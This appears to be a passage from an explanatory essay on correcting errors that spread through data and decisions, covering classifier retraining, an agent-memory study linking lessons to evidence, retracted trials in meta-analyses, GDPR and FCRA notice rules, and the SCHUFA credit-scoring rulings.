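If the marketplace has used the phone seller's label to train a new fraud classifier, deleting the label from the training data doesn't change the classifier. Similarly, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the reward that apparently encouraged this was removed. Retraining without the faulty data is the sure remedy, but it can be expensive. One way to reduce the expense is to train ten models on separate tenths of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Removing a label then requires retraining only one model, but the classifier may be less accurate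 because each model is trained on less data. Retraining is probably not worthwhile for a single wrong label among 100,000, but it might be for a thousand wrong labels with the same freight-forwarder pattern.

Copies are hard to recall when nobody knows where they are. Even the owner of a known copy can be slow to act, as the years of vulnerable Log4j downloads show. Hopkins and colleagues say that AI systems increasingly use one another's outputs as inputs or training data, and that an output often can't be traced to its source because different sources could have produced it. For example, a risk score of 0.7 in a lender's files looks the same whichever model produced it.

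### Lessons linked to their evidence

Some recent AI agents link each stored lesson to the experience it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary of why a past attempt succeeded or failed and to the full record of that attempt. The agent reads all the lessons before a new task. Its instructions are to check the sources if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

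The researchers first examined 355 cases in which agents with various kinds of memory failed tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed. In 20% of all 355 cases, the lesson was wrong. One wrong lesson was that a household task was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp, although the record of the original attempt contradicted this.

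They then tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. "Regression" here is the share of tasks that an agent failed even though it usually solved them without memory:

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons without sources | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

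The 9.7% comes from running the agent again without memory, so it reflects ordinary inconsistency. Most of the improvement in the average score came from the lessons, and the links added 3.2 points. Failures that the judge attributed to wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13.

The agent with links to sources was also instructed to use them, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the links. In the text-based tasks, this agent did better than the one without links even in runs where it never opened one, although its lead was larger when it did. The instructions may have made it more cautious, but there could be another cause.

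WikiTrace checks lessons but never edits or deletes them, so each new agent may have to discover the same mistake again. But each lesson is labeled with the attempt it came from, so someone who learned that an attempt was faulty could at least find the lessons drawn from it. Finding the decisions that used those lessons would require more records.

### How far a withdrawn finding travels

Medical journals formally withdraw a finding by retracting the article. By then, other researchers may have included the result in a systematic review, which gathers the studies on a question and often includes a meta-analysis. Doctors' guidelines rely on these reviews.

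Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, followed this chain for 1,330 retracted clinical trials. They searched 82,398 citations and found 847 systematic reviews that had used the trials' data in 4,095 meta-analyses. They reproduced 3,902 of these exactly. They then applied the rerun test on a large scale by removing the retracted trials and running each analysis again.

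| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
| --- | --- |
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

(The percentages take account of the fact that many of the analyses share trials or come from the same review.)

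About four in five analyses kept both their direction and their significance. Analyses with few trials were more likely to change. Removing a sound trial would sometimes change a result too, because less data makes it less certain, so the changes don't measure only the harm done by bad data. A retraction also doesn't prove that a trial's result was false, though about 71% of these retractions involved problems with the data.

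Only 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials (23.5%) had entered any of the meta-analyses. Xu and colleagues say that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only those 312 trials. The average across all 1,330 is about 0.6.

They also found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from 68 reviews whose results had changed substantially. The number of guidelines that relied on a changed result may be smaller, because a guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed. One review compared two drugs for nausea after surgery. Removing the retracted trials left only 3 of 19 and reversed the direction of the effect, but the guideline that cited the review had not used that comparison. The review also examined whether one of the drugs caused dizziness. All eight trials behind that result had been retracted, which left no evidence for it,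 yet the guideline described the safety of such drugs as well established.

Retracting a trial often failed to stop new reviews from using it. Of the 847 reviews, 38.3% came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Some reviewers had probably finished collecting studies before the retraction, but a final check would have caught it. Existing reviews were corrected even less often. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

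This result is discouraging because medical reviews are unusually easy to correct. They list the trials they used and usually publish enough numbers for someone to repeat the analysis. But nobody has the job of telling a review's authors that a trial it used has been retracted and making sure they respond.

### Who has to be told?

Under Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that corrects or erases someone's personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks.

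The US Fair Credit Reporting Act leaves more to the individual. When a credit agency deletes inaccurate or unverifiable information, the consumer can ask it to notify specific recipients who got a report containing that information within the past two years for employment purposes, or within the past six months for any other purpose. A consumer who doesn't know about this right, or who has forgotten where they applied, may not ask for anyone to be notified.

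Neither rule requires the recipient to reopen its decision. The notices also go only to direct recipients, not to organizations further down the chain. In the EU, a recipient that corrects its own copy must notify the organizations it passed the data to, so a correction can travel down the chain if everyone along it acts.

It can also be unclear whether a judgment needs correcting. If a score gives someone a 20% chance of missing payments and they never miss one, the score may still have been reasonable. An error is easier to establish if the agency recorded the wrong birth date, used another person's debts or miscalculated.

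### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified in court documents as OQ asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase some of her data. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret. It said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

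Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

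The court ruled this way partly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, such scoring is illegal unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents.

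Whether the ruling applies depends on how much the score affects decisions, rather than how many lenders receive it. It might not cover a score that 1,000 lenders bought and mostly ignored, despite the large fan-out, but it could cover one that settled the outcome at a single bank.

Later rulings have kept this approach. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* reports that the court reaffirmed it in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though a mobile phone company could be considered the final decision-maker. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025, Austria's data protection authority barred the agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for automated decisions without the complainant's consent.

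Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled on October 21, 2026 on how to prove that a decision relied on a score. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the case, in which a man's estimated chances of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in reports to the same bank, with no explanation. The court held that SCHUFA must explain its calculation to a person only if someone else relied mainly on the score in deciding about a contract with them. But if a company turned the person down around the time it received the score, courts should presume that the score was the main reason unless SCHUFA produces evidence that it wasn't. The court sent the case back to a lower court, so the man had not yet won an explanation.

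In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption because banks and SCHUFA used to send people back and forth between them. But she objects that people can demand a full explanation only after the score has harmed them. This also delays correction, since a person who could examine the calculation earlier might find the error before any lender used the score.

The law is still changing. A new German provision on scoring took effect on November 20, 2026. It creates an exception to the EU ban on automated decisions, but organizations still need a separate legal basis for processing the data, according to the German data protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten*, 2026). EU governments have also agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating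 stance on Digital Omnibus*), but negotiations on the final text had not begun as of late October 2026.

### Should the maker or the user be responsible?

The best argument for holding the maker of a score liable is that one repair can protect everyone. For example, a fault in a credit agency's data might cause each of 50 lenders to wrongly refuse 20 people a year, at a cost of $300 per person. The total harm would be $300,000 a year, and the agency could fix the fault for $40,000. If only the lenders were liable, each would owe $6,000 a year, so none would pay for the repair alone. If the agency were liable, it would save money by fixing the fault. The agency also knows how it made the score, which was central to the EU court's argument about the gap.

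Whoever uses a credit score knows what is at stake in the decision and often has other evidence. A bank, for example, can check an applicant's payslips, but it would have less reason to do so if the credit agency had to pay for every wrong refusal. The agency also can't foresee every use of its scores. A landlord might use a score designed for small loans to choose tenants, and the agency might never find out.

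US law puts more weight on the user's role. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say so, name the agency that supplied the report, and state that the agency did not make the decision. The German appeals court OLG Bamberg took a similar view in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), nine months before the federal ruling. It held that producing or passing on a score is not enough for a claim against the credit agency if a third party then makes its own responsible decision.

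Much of this disagreement is about the facts of how banks use the score. A bank that weighs it against other evidence largely makes its own decision, but if the bank refuses almost everyone below a cutoff, the agency has in effect decided for it. Pfitzer reports that the federal court was not persuaded by the argument that banks have a legal duty to assess borrowers themselves, because the duty doesn't determine how much weight the score carries in practice. A bank could find out how much the score matters by rerunning a sample of past applications with different scores.

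Even if the maker of a judgment is responsible for it, its users still have to do some of the correction. A credit agency can withdraw a wrong score, correct it and notify lenders, but only the lender that refused a loan can reverse that decision, and only if it knows which refusals relied on the score.
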